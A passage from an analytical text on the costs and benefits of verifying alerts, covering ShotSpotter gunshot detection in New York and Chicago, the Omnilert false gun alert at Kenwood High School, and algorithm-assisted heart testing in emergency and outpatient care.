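The auditors found that officers took 3 minutes 50 seconds to arrive after a ShotSpotter alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. Published figures had suggested a difference of five minutes, but they were misleading because the 911 average included robberies, burglaries and other emergencies.

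The NYPD replied that a witness may hesitate before calling, and the auditors measured response time only from the call. This is a fair objection, but the ShotSpotter response time also leaves out the 43 seconds an alert takes to reach the police. Measured from the gunshot, officers responding to an alert arrive after 4 minutes 33 seconds. They arrive ahead of officers responding to a call by 55 seconds plus however long the witness waits, so a two-minute wait would make the lead nearly three minutes.

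The measured difference in response time also depends on how arrivals are recorded. South Side Weekly compared two sets of figures from Chicago. Officers' own logs showed that they reached ShotSpotter alerts more than two minutes faster than 911 calls, but Northeastern University researchers used the GPS positions of patrol cars and found a difference of about ten seconds. The Detroit study found no measurable effect on average response time.

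Topper and Ferrazares found no lasting change in the numbers of gun victims, gun arrests or gun crimes solved in Chicago after the system arrived, although officers were going to about twice as many reports of gunfire. This counts against the possibility that faster arrivals might save some people from bleeding to death, an effect that averages over mostly harmless incidents could hide. It also counts against the NYPD's argument about deterrence, at least for Chicago.

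### The callers who wait

The NYPD told the auditors that it doesn't call in officers on overtime to answer alerts, because officers already on patrol respond to them. Other people who need those officers may then wait longer. Chicago installed ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, which allowed economists to measure the effect on response times. They compared response times before and after each district received the system with those in districts that didn't have it.

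In the version published in the *Journal of Human Resources*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) report that dispatchers took 22 per cent longer to send an officer to calls unrelated to gunfire. Officers arrived 13 per cent later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9 per cent. About 3 per cent of urgent calls had led to an arrest, so the 9 per cent fall means roughly three fewer arrests per thousand calls.

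According to the 2024 draft, officers arrived about two minutes later on average at the most urgent calls. Chicago police were answering around 70 ShotSpotter alerts a day, which took about 75 officer-hours. Arrivals slowed by 17 per cent on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, compared with 8 per cent on better-staffed days, as one would expect if the alerts were using up scarce officers. Police also arrived more than a minute later at calls connected with medical emergencies, and ambulance crews may have to wait for the police before entering a dangerous scene.

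The estimate for arrivals is weaker because officers hadn't recorded their arrival in about 45 per cent of cases, but the dispatch times were complete and also showed a delay. The city opened new police data centres around the same time, and the results held when the economists controlled for them.

In Chicago, each extra alert in a district delayed the average arrival that day by 8 seconds. A typical district had 73 urgent calls a day, so one alert added almost ten minutes to the callers' combined wait. In New York, officers made 6.7 visits without a confirmation for every shooting they confirmed. If each of those visits caused as much delay as in Chicago, other callers would wait a combined 65 minutes per confirmed shooting, which payroll figures would not show. The delay would be smaller if New York has more officers to spare, as it may.

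Chicago switched the system off in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project reports in *Chicago After Shotspotter* that officers then reached urgent calls 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had had the sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. SoundThinking objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis wasn't peer reviewed, had no published method and didn't account for the seasons. The comparison with other areas partly answers the objection about seasons, since winter affects the whole city, although busier districts may change more with the seasons. Robert Vargas, the sociologist who wrote the analysis, said that he hadn't meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). The earlier study is much stronger evidence than this analysis.

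VerBruggen (2025), writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, assesses the alerts more favourably. He argues that they lead officers to casings and abandoned guns they would otherwise miss, and usually take up only a small share of police time. He accepts that the burden will be greater in understaffed cities.

How much a visit delays other calls therefore changes from hour to hour. When patrol cars are idle, answering an alert delays almost nothing, so even a small chance of finding a victim justifies it. When callers are already waiting, the same alert may not be worth answering first. Chicago gave every ShotSpotter alert the same priority as a life-threatening 911 call. A dispatcher could instead rank an unsupported alert below a caller who reports an attack in progress, and move it up if a second caller or a street camera supports it. Officers would then sometimes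 reach a victim late when nobody had called, and about a quarter of the shootings confirmed in June had no call. But fewer armed officers would rush to false alarms, which can also cause harm, as happened at Kenwood High School, discussed in the next section.

### Who pays for a false alert

New York's contract penalises SoundThinking for missing shootings but not for sending officers to fireworks. Since March 2022, the company has had to score at least 90 per cent on

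alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed).

If a borough falls short in two months of a quarter, the company owes the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees.

False alerts raise the score. In July 2022, Manhattan had 95 alerts, 7 missed shootings and 11 others that the software or a reviewer had wrongly dismissed, for a score of 84 per cent. Another 67 alerts would have raised it to 90 per cent, even if all of them had been false and the system had still missed the same 18 shootings.

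At the June average of 31 minutes per unsuccessful visit, those 67 alerts would have taken 35 hours of police time, or 70 with two officers at each. The company would have paid for none of that time, so a reviewer who can't tell whether a sound was gunfire has good reason to leave the question to the police. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) calls this a strong incentive to over-report. The audit doesn't show that reviewers acted on this incentive. SoundThinking says it improved coverage in Manhattan by moving and replacing sensors. All five boroughs scored above 90 per cent in the first half of 2023.

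Fining the company for every unconfirmed alert would create the opposite problem, because reviewers would hold back doubtful sounds that might be real. A better contract would charge the company the cost of each visit and pay it what each confirmed shooting is worth. Reviewers would then have to weigh the same cost and benefit as the police. Someone independent would have to count the confirmed shootings, because the police would save money by recording fewer. Reviewers might also find other ways to adapt, as discussed in a later section.

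### The contract since the audit

The comptroller recommended that the NYPD not renew the contract without a fuller evaluation. The NYPD refused, saying that ending the service "may endanger the public" and that it couldn't complete an evaluation before the contract expired in December 2024. The auditors pointed out that almost six months remained.

The NYPD then signed a renewal that was to run until December 2027. In February 2025, the New York City Comptroller declined to register it. His reasons were that the renewal added an optional extra year, which the city's rules didn't allow, and that the NYPD had signed changed terms without the necessary legal approval. He said the audit played no part in the decision because his power over registration covers only procedure. His statement leaves open whether a corrected version could go ahead, so it doesn't settle the contract's status in 2026.

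Other cities have been reconsidering the system. Denver's police plan to phase it out by the end of 2026 and then invite new bids. Detroit's police asked for a nine-month, $2 million extension while the city considers bids from SoundThinking and two competitors. Divya Ramjee, who co-wrote the Detroit study, told Michigan Public that the study's conclusions could have been firmer if the city had released more data on ambulance response times and what happened to victims.

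## The false gun alert at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches security camera footage for guns. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that the company's staff look at flagged images before passing them to a school. Baltimore County, Maryland, bought the system in 2023 and had it running in all its schools by spring 2024. The district's own safety staff review the alerts Omnilert passes on and either validate each one, which means telling the police, or cancel it.

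The claim is that someone at a school has a gun. The safety staff's review is the first check, and an armed police visit is the verification. As with New York's gunshot alerts, the visit is also a response to the danger. But to find out whether a student has a gun, officers must confront the student, whereas they may be able to search a street for shell casings without disturbing anyone.

### What happened on 20 October 2025

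Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School, was waiting outside with three friends after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. The table uses the official timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
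| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The four students sued the county, the school board, Omnilert and several officials in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the students say that at least six police cars came and that officers, many with guns drawn, made all four kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. The officers found no gun. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports instead that officers detained all four but searched only one.

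The same CBS News article says the alert was canceled after the search. The district, Omnilert and the students all place the cancellation before anyone called the police, so the correct answer had been available for 11 minutes when the principal made her report.

### How likely a gun was

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. The office found that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1 per cent had needed to be reported to the police, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Omnilert's reviewers should already have approved these alerts, so the figure describes the chance that an alert needs to be reported to the police after the company has approved it but before the district has checked it.

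WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the students' lawsuit restates the finding as a false positive rate of more than 99 per cent. The two aren't quite the same, because the software can correctly detect a gun that doesn't call for police, such as a security guard's holstered pistol.

The students also say the alert carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent. A principal shouldn't use that number as *p* unless she knows that about nine in ten alerts with the same rating are real. Fewer than one alert in a hundred requires the police, so that could be true only if such high ratings were very rare.

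Their lawyer, Lon Engel, says the county has 12 false positives a day, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. If he is right, each of the district's 165 schools averages about one every two weeks. Sending armed officers to every false positive would take more than 4,000 visits a year, so the system is usable only if somebody cancels nearly every alert and officers are not sent after a cancellation.

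### The decision with and without the cancellation

Suppose that when a student really has a gun, a police visit saves a life one time in 20. At $10 million a life, as in the New York example, *V* is $500,000. By default, the police don't come and nobody acts on the alert. Sending officers is worthwhile when *pV* exceeds *c*.

Police time is a small part of *c*. Six officers for an hour at $100 each cost $600. The other costs fall on the people the officers check, and the amounts here are invented. If one such visit in 10,000 ends with officers killing someone, that risk adds $1,000. Fear and lasting distress might add $5,000 for each of four students, and lost trust among students and families another $4,000. The total is $25,600.

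A generous estimate of *p*, based on the inspector general's figure, is 1 per cent. Suppose the district's reviewers cancel 5 per cent of alerts that show a real threat and nearly all the others. The likelihood ratio of a cancellation is then about 0.05, which lowers *p* to one in 2,000.

| What the principal knows | *p* | Value of sending police | Net of police time | Net of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
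| The alert only | 1% | $5,000 | $4,400 | −$20,600 |
| The alert and the cancellation | 0.05% | $250 | −$350 | −$25,350 |

If the principal knows about the cancellation, she shouldn't call the police, even if she ignores the students' interests. If she doesn't know, the answer depends on whether she counts the harm to them. A visit looks worthwhile if the only cost is police time. It stops being worthwhile once the harm exceeds $1,100 for each of the four students, which is a low value to put on being held at gunpoint.

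The conclusion about cancelled alerts holds even if the reviewers aren't very reliable. If they wrongly cancelled as many real threats as they validated, only about 1 per cent of cancelled alerts would be real. Sending police to a cancelled alert would then be worth about $5,000, far below the full cost.

### Costs that fall on the person checked

Allen told a local television station he had wondered whether he was about to die, according to a CNN report in the AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). A month later, his grandfather said Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him. The students say that the handcuffs hurt them and that rumours spread through the school that they had been carrying weapons, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*.

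They also say that an officer thanked them for not running away, because running "would have been a real problem". If he did, he recognised that a frightened teenager's reaction could have turned a false alarm into a shooting. The risk of injury therefore belongs in *c*, even though nobody was seriously injured that evening.

None of these harms appears in a police or school budget, and the students had no say in the decision. Someone who counts only her own organisation's costs will order too many checks of this kind. A successful lawsuit would make the defendants pay for part of the harm, so a school board that expects to pay damages has a financial reason to consider that harm beforehand. But a court can compensate only students who sue, and only long after the check.

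The harm may also fall more heavily on some students. All four are Black, and Allen's grandfather suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it considers objects and movement, not race or gender. But software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, so a comparison of false alerts between groups would be better evidence. But it wouldn't settle the grandfather's other question, whether the principal would have reported a group of white students.

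### Cheaper checks before an armed response

A principal who is worried by an image and hasn't seen the cancellation has options besides ignoring the image and calling armed officers. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Check | Time | What happened at Kenwood |
|---|---|---|
| Read the later messages about the alert | Seconds | The principal overlooked the cancellation |
| Telephone the district's safety staff | A minute or two | She tried to contact them at some point, apparently without success |
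| Ask a police recipient of the alert about its status | A minute or two | Ten police employees had received it, but the responding officers still came |
| Show the image to the responding officers | Seconds | The students say the officers had it and didn't look |

Suppose the principal is about to report the alert but can first call someone who knows the result of the review. About 99 times in 100, she learns that the reviewers have cancelled the alert and avoids a police visit that costs $25,600. The reviewers are occasionally wrong, which costs an average of $250 per call, so calling saves about $25,000 on average. If the call took two minutes and that delay reduced the good the police could do by a tenth, the expected loss from waiting would be $500.

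She could have avoided even that delay by telephoning the reviewers while the cars were on their way, since six minutes passed between her report and the first officer's arrival. The confrontation causes most of the harm, so a dispatcher who learned of the cancellation at 7:22 could still have prevented nearly all of it.

### The argument for sending the police anyway

A missed gun can lead to several deaths, and there may be no time to correct the mistake. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing one student and wounding another. Police cannot respond in 17 seconds, so they can prevent such a shooting only by arriving before it starts. Reviewers who spend a minute or two on an image can also be wrong, and a principal who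 sees what looks like a gun and stays silent may have to live with having failed to prevent a shooting.

These are good reasons to doubt the *V* of $500,000. If a police visit saved a life in one of every four cases involving a real gun, instead of one in 20, *V* would be $2.5 million, and sending police on the alert alone would almost break even. A principal who feared a massacre and hadn't seen the cancellation could reasonably have wanted officers to set off while she found out more.

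The argument for a visit is much weaker once she knows about the cancellation. If the chance of a real gun is one in 2,000, a visit would have to save about five lives for every real gun to justify its cost. Antioch doesn't support overriding a cancellation either. The school had Omnilert, but no camera running the software had the gun in view, so reviewers had no alert to cancel. Better camera coverage or metal detectors might have helped.

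The benefit of the alerts is also uncertain. Undark reports little or no empirical evidence that AI systems have prevented a shooting in a real setting such as a school. Julian Jones, a county councilman who had demanded a review, said the district and the police showed him cases in which Omnilert helped "prevent bad outcomes", but he did not describe any of them in his statement.

### A lost result or an overreaction

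The principal may have known that the reviewers had cleared the student and called for help anyway, or she may never have learned their answer. The right change for the district depends on which happened. Clearer messages would not stop someone who distrusts the reviewers, and someone who doesn't know they cleared the student can't correctly apply a stricter rule about when to call the police.

The inspector general's findings suggest that the principal missed the cancellation at first, whereas Engel says that she "overrides" it. She opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image on her phone. Investigators concluded that zooming in on the student's hand could make a user overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told them that she noticed this text only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

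Her account is self-interested, and she is now a defendant. But it fits the way the messages worked, and she would have had no obvious reason to send police after a student if she had known that three officials had just cleared them. Even *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing the students, blames gaps in how officials communicated the cancellation and acted on it. The record so far therefore suggests that she made her report mainly because the result was not passed on to her.

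The missed cancellation doesn't explain everything that followed. The district says that principals receive alerts only "for awareness", and that they should take concerns to its central safety staff. Even without the cancellation, the principal had only an unconfirmed alert, of a kind that rarely requires the police. According to UA.News, which relays an account in Ars Technica, her message to the resource officer said that the object "might not" be a weapon. By the time the first car arrived, officers were responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". If both accounts are accurate, neither the principal's doubt nor the reviewers' verdict reached the officers.

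Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Omnilert says all of them also received the cancellation. Sending both messages so widely didn't ensure that the people making decisions knew the result of the review, and it gave more people the chance to reopen a case the reviewers had closed.

### Whether the process worked as designed

Omnilert said at the time that its system "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The company said its staff forwarded the image within seconds because it closely resembled a gun, and that its involvement ended when the district resolved the alert. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program had done what it was supposed to do by prompting people to look. The county police said their officers responded proportionally to the information they had, according to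 Particle.news' *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance*.

The process worked as Rogers described for only the first two minutes. A system that sends doubtful images to people will produce false alerts, and the district's reviewers handled this one quickly and correctly. In the third step Rogers described, the police respond after someone has verified a credible threat, but at Kenwood they responded after three people had decided there was no threat.

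The police have a better defence if their officers knew only that someone had reported a person with a weapon. Such a report justifies a far more cautious approach than an alert with a 1 per cent chance of being real. The defence fails if, as the students claim, the officers were carrying a picture of the crisp packet and didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

By November 2026, Omnilert had said that the students' experience "should not have happened" and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. It still considered missing a real gun the worst possible outcome, so it sends anything that could be a firearm for review. This policy makes sense only if the review is cheap and its result reaches everyone who might act on the alert.

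### What the district changed

The inspector general recommended training executive staff and the county police twice a year and reviewing how many people receive alerts. The district had told investigators that it trained administrators before switching the system on, but it produced no attendance logs. The inspector general also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

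Training helps people remember to check an alert's status, but changing the messages would make them rely less on memory. The link in the original text could open an image marked "cancelled". The district could also delay alerts sent for awareness until the reviewers have finished. At Kenwood the delay would have been about two minutes, and the principal would never have received an unresolved alert. The safety staff would still see every image immediately, so the delay wouldn't slow a police response to a threat they validated.

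A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Staff moved students while officers searched the building, and the officers found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

The students are suing for damages and for an order barring the district from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has yet ruled on their allegations. The district told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

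## Ordering heart tests: doctors compared with an algorithm

Baltimore County has no count of the shootings its gun alerts prevented, so anyone valuing a police visit there has to guess *V*. Hospitals have better data because they record which patients doctors test, what the tests find and who later falls ill. Doctors have also analyzed tests this way since Pauker and Kassirer published their two thresholds in 1980.

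*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019), which later appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, used such records to examine how emergency doctors test for a blocked artery in the heart. In this case a doctor, rather than an AI system, judges whether to suspect a blockage. The study used an algorithm to find groups of patients for whom doctors might be ordering the wrong tests.

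### Tests for a blocked artery

A sudden blockage in a heart artery can kill within minutes or cause heart failure years later, but its symptoms often resemble acid reflux or a strained muscle. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for the blockage on an X-ray. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause a stroke or kidney failure. A stress test monitors the heart during exercise. It is safer and costs thousands, but a patient who fails it still needs catheterization.

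Acting on the claim "this patient has a blockage" usually means inserting a stent, a metal tube that holds the artery open. The cardiologist has to see the blockage to know where to put the stent, so nobody can act on the claim without verifying it. Only the lower end of the verification band therefore matters, as with the tank whose safety code required an inspector.

The data covered 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded patients aged 80 or over and those already gravely ill. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterization in 2.9 per cent of visits, and 14.6 per cent of the tested patients then received a stent or bypass surgery.

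The algorithm used up to 16,405 facts available when each patient arrived, including past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom. It learned to predict which tests would lead to treatment. The economists then evaluated it on patients who were not in its training data.

### Too many tests for low-risk patients

Among tested patients, about 1 per cent of the tenth with the lowest predicted risk received treatment, compared with 55 per cent of the tenth with the highest. To calculate a price from these rates, Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated how many years of life each patient would lose to a blockage and assumed, based on clinical trials, that a stent prevents a quarter of that loss.

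Tests cost $1,352,466 per year of life saved for the lowest-risk fifth of patients, $318,603 for the next fifth, and $46,017 for the highest-risk fifth. At a common American limit of $150,000 per year of life saved, 62 per cent of the tests weren't worth buying.

The average over all tests was $89,714, which looks like good value. A hospital that checked only the average would keep every test, including those on the lowest-risk patients.

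The study counts a stent as a positive test, so any stents that patients didn't need would make testing look more productive than it is. Needless stents therefore can't explain why so many tests appear wasteful.

### Patients whom nobody tested

It is harder to show that doctors test too little. Doctors tested only 38 per cent of the patients in the highest-risk fifth, but they may have had good reasons not to test the others. Unlike the algorithm, doctors could see how a patient looked and read the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

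The economists took this objection seriously because their results supported it. The patients set aside to evaluate the algorithm had 266 positive tests. Taken at face value, the predictions implied another 2,738 positives among the high-risk patients whom doctors hadn't tested, which is implausible. When the economists added ECG recordings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 per cent of patients, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

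They therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days, rather than using the predictions to fill in the missing test results. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart damage diagnosed late. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2 per cent. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1 per cent, too low to justify testing everyone. But it was 15.6 per cent in the highest-risk group, which contained about one untested patient in 700, and 6.8 per cent in the next group, which was five times as large.

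A doctor might have recognised that these patients were at high risk but decided that they were too frail for a stent. She would still order an ECG or a blood test for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, because both are cheap and help her choose other treatments. The economists therefore looked separately at untested patients who had also gone without one of these basic checks. Among those at highest risk, 4.3 per cent of patients without an ECG and 6.6 per cent of those without a troponin test had a serious event, so some doctors had evidently not suspected a heart problem.

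The study also uses a natural experiment. Testing rates vary between emergency shifts, and patients don't choose their shift. On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better over the following year. But for patients in the highest-risk fifth, arriving during the highest-testing shifts rather than the lowest-testing ones cut the one-year death rate by about 2.6 percentage points, or about a third.

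This is the best evidence in the study that more tests would have helped, though it assumes that shifts affect long-term health only through testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that a generally better team should also help low-risk patients, and they found no such benefit. Their reply is good but not conclusive, because a more careful team might help the sickest patients most. The experiment also can't show whether testing would help patients who go untested even on high-testing shifts.

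The number of worthwhile tests that doctors failed to order is uncertain. The cautious estimate is 15.6 per cent of the number they did order, and the highest is 99.5 per cent. In a national sample of 4.4 million Medicare visits, which had less detailed records, the economists classed 53 per cent of tests as wasteful and estimated that the missing tests equalled at least 18 per cent of the number ordered.

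### Why cutting all testing fails

Hospitals that earn money from each test have a reason to order too many. If this incentive were the only problem, doctors would rank patients correctly by risk but test some whose risk was too low to justify it, and paying less for tests would remove the least useful ones. But the incentive can't explain why doctors also fail to test some high-risk patients. Doctors who misjudge risk can both test low-risk patients unnecessarily and miss high-risk ones.

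The table shows what share of patients Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that doctors tested on different shifts.

| Patients | Lowest-testing shifts | Highest-testing shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted risk | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Highest predicted risk | 5.8% | 32.3% |

The low-testing shifts ordered 87 per cent fewer tests for the lowest-risk patients, but also 82 per cent fewer for the highest-risk ones. A hospital that pushed every shift to test this little would save money on useless tests but lose most of the valuable ones. If it pushed every shift to test more, it would order more of the valuable tests but also spend more on useless ones.

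In a simulation that moved tests to the patients who would benefit, the number of tests fell by 47 per cent. Patients whom doctors currently don't test received 29 per cent of the remaining tests, and the average cost per life-year fell from $89,714 to $59,390.

### Where doctors go wrong

To study the errors, the economists built a series of simpler algorithms that used between 0 and 1,500 facts about each patient. The one that best predicted test results used 224 facts, while the one that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49. The extra information in the larger model helped predict who had a blockage but had no detectable effect on whom doctors tested. Doctors weighted most of the 49 facts fairly well, so their main failing was leaving out many small clues that together improve the prediction.

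Doctors also relied too heavily on symptoms typical of a heart attack, and too little on earlier laboratory results and vital signs. At the same predicted risk, for example, patients who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. Doctors can therefore easily miss a blockage that causes only nausea.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this part of the study exploratory. It uses only recorded facts, and a doctor's response to chest pain may partly reflect something she noticed that isn't in the record. More experienced doctors ordered fewer tests and matched them better to risk, which suggests that feedback helps. The laboratory experiments in a later section show more directly how people misjudge the value of information.

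### Software that flags a weak heart

Other software, trained on many patients, uses the ECG to flag people likely to have a low ejection fraction. Doctors rarely see signs of this on an ECG themselves. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A low value, usually defined as 50 per cent or less, or 40 or less, can precede heart failure by years, and early drug treatment can delay that failure. Doctors can verify the software's claim with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

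*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 13,631 patients in a Taiwanese hospital, none of them under a heart specialist's care. The software read every patient's ECG, but only doctors treating a randomly chosen half saw its warnings. Within 30 days, these doctors had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5 per cent of their patients, compared with 1.1 per cent in the other half. They ordered scans for a similar share of patients, 17.1 per cent compared with 17.3 per cent in the other half.

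Doctors who saw the warnings scanned 231 of 629 flagged patients and found 79 cases (34 per cent of those scanned). In the other half, the software flagged 583 patients, but no one saw the warnings. Doctors scanned 248 of these patients and found 50 cases (20 per cent). The warnings therefore seem to have helped doctors choose which high-risk patients to scan, perhaps because they consulted cardiologists more often. Deaths within 30 days didn't differ, but a month is too short to show the benefit of drugs that delay heart failure.

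In EAGLE, an earlier American trial, the extra diagnoses came instead from ordering more scans. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors scanned 50 per cent of flagged patients when they saw the algorithm's result and 38 per cent when they didn't. About 22 per cent of the scans in both groups found an ejection fraction of 40 per cent or less.

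When doctors in EAGLE could see the software's results, only 1.3 per cent of the scans they ordered for unflagged patients found the condition. At the $1,801 per scan that Thao and colleagues assume, finding one case costs about $141,000 among unflagged patients, compared with $7,900 among flagged patients. Doctors order many of the scans of unflagged patients to look for other problems, so the difference doesn't mean they should stop ordering them.

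Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled these two trials with a third, of pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. They found 36 per cent more diagnoses with the software, or one extra for every 204 patients screened, and no clear change in the number of scans. They rate the certainty of the evidence on diagnoses as high in their text but low in their table. The low rating is the better guide, because every woman in the Nigerian trial's software group had a scan, so nobody can tell how many of the extra cases were found because of the software.

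### Whether the extra diagnoses are worth their cost

Thao and colleagues combined the EAGLE results with a model of patients' later lives. They estimate that the software costs $27,858 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year in full health) overall and $1,651 for outpatients. Both figures are well below the usual American limits of $50,000 to $100,000. Several members of the team have filed patents on such software and licensed it to a company.

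The headline figure is hard to reconcile with the trial. In the model, the software adds 0.0139 healthy years per patient, but in EAGLE it led to only about 2.5 extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, so each extra diagnosis would have to add more than five healthy years. Patients with a low ejection fraction have fewer than seven healthy years left in the same model, and treatment only lowers their yearly chance of heart failure from 9.8 to 6.5 per cent. The figure also improves, to $23,328, if doctors treat only half of the patients they diagnose. It should get worse, because the hospital would pay for the same tests and get half the benefit.

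For every 1,000 patients in EAGLE, the software cost $50,000 at the assumed $50 per reading. About ten extra echocardiograms cost $18,000, and follow-up scans for the new cases cost $6,000. The total is roughly $30,000 per extra diagnosis, excluding drugs. The software is probably worth buying if early treatment adds one healthy year, but not if it adds a quarter of a year. The price of a reading matters more than the price of an echocardiogram. Doubling the echocardiogram price would add about $7,000 per extra diagnosis, while free software would save $20,000.

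*Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of AI-Based 12-Lead Electrocardiogram Screening for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, predicts that the software would save money and improve health in South Korea. It assumes that a quarter of healthy adults at a routine check-up now have an echocardiogram, and that the software wrongly flags only 0.6 per cent of people with normal hearts. Most of the saving would presumably come from scans that doctors stop ordering. Neither the Taiwanese trial nor EAGLE found a meaningful drop in scans, so a hospital shouldn't count on this saving until its doctors are ordering fewer of them.

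### How prevalence and the price of a scan change the answer

The Taiwanese software catches 72.4 per cent of low ejection fractions and wrongly flags 10.9 per cent of normal hearts, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 6.6. Suppose finding and treating a case is worth $20,000 after the cost of the drugs. A scan is then worth buying when *p*, the probability that the patient has a low ejection fraction, is above *c*/*V*, the price of the scan divided by that $20,000. This threshold is 9 per cent at $1,801 a scan and 3 per cent at $600.

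| Share of patients with the condition | *p* if flagged | *p* if not flagged | Whom to scan at $1,801 | Whom to scan at $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3% | 0.3% | Nobody | Flagged patients |
| 2% | 11.9% | 0.6% | Flagged patients | Flagged patients |
| 5% | 25.9% | 1.6% | Flagged patients | Flagged patients |
| 10% | 42.5% | 3.3% | Flagged patients | Everybody |

When the best choice is to scan nobody or everybody, the software is worth nothing, because its result doesn't change what the doctor does. At $1,801 a scan, the software is useful only if between about 1.5 and 24 per cent of patients have the condition. At $600, the range falls to about 0.5 to 9 per cent. Cheaper scans therefore make the software more useful for healthy people at a check-up and less useful for patients on a cardiac ward.

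The first row resembles an old objection to giving healthy people ECGs. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (2025) cites evidence that such screening often leads to costly follow-up tests with no demonstrable benefit. A cheaper scan would weaken that objection, but the savings may be modest at first. *AI task-shifting for echocardiographic LVEF assessment in Singapore* estimates that letting novices scan patients with an AI-guided device would cut the cost of a diagnosis from S$1,403 to S$1,185, or about 16 per cent.

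### Net benefit

Accuracy is a poor way to judge such software. If 2 per cent of patients have a low ejection fraction, the Taiwanese software classifies 89 per cent of patients correctly, while a doctor who assumes every heart is normal is right 98 per cent of the time but finds no cases. Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, avoids this problem by subtracting a penalty for each false alarm from the number of true cases found.

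Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, explain that the rate of exchange follows from the risk at which a doctor would act. Suppose she prescribes statins to patients whose risk of heart disease is above 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent she is indifferent, so for her the benefit of treating one patient who would have fallen ill equals the harm of treating nine who wouldn't. If *z* is the threshold, each false alarm therefore cancels *z*/(1 − *z*) of a true case, and

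net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × *z*/(1 − *z*).

For the echocardiogram at $1,801, *z* is 9 per cent, so about ten unnecessary scans offset the benefit of one useful scan. Among 1,000 patients of whom 20 have the condition, the software correctly flags 14.5 and wrongly flags 107. The false alarms offset the benefit of finding 10.6 true cases, leaving a net benefit of 3.9 cases per 1,000 patients. The net benefit is zero by definition if nobody is scanned and −77 if everybody is, so the doctor should scan the flagged patients.

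A useful scan is worth $18,199 after subtracting its cost, so 3.9 cases per 1,000 are worth about $71 per patient. The formula leaves out the software's price. At $50 per reading, the software is only just worth using. If half as many patients had the condition, even free software would have a negative net benefit.

The result depends on *z*, and doctors may disagree about how many unnecessary scans one diagnosis justifies. Researchers therefore usually calculate net benefit for a range of plausible thresholds. If the software has the higher net benefit at every threshold, the doctors can use it without settling their disagreement.

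### What another validation study is worth

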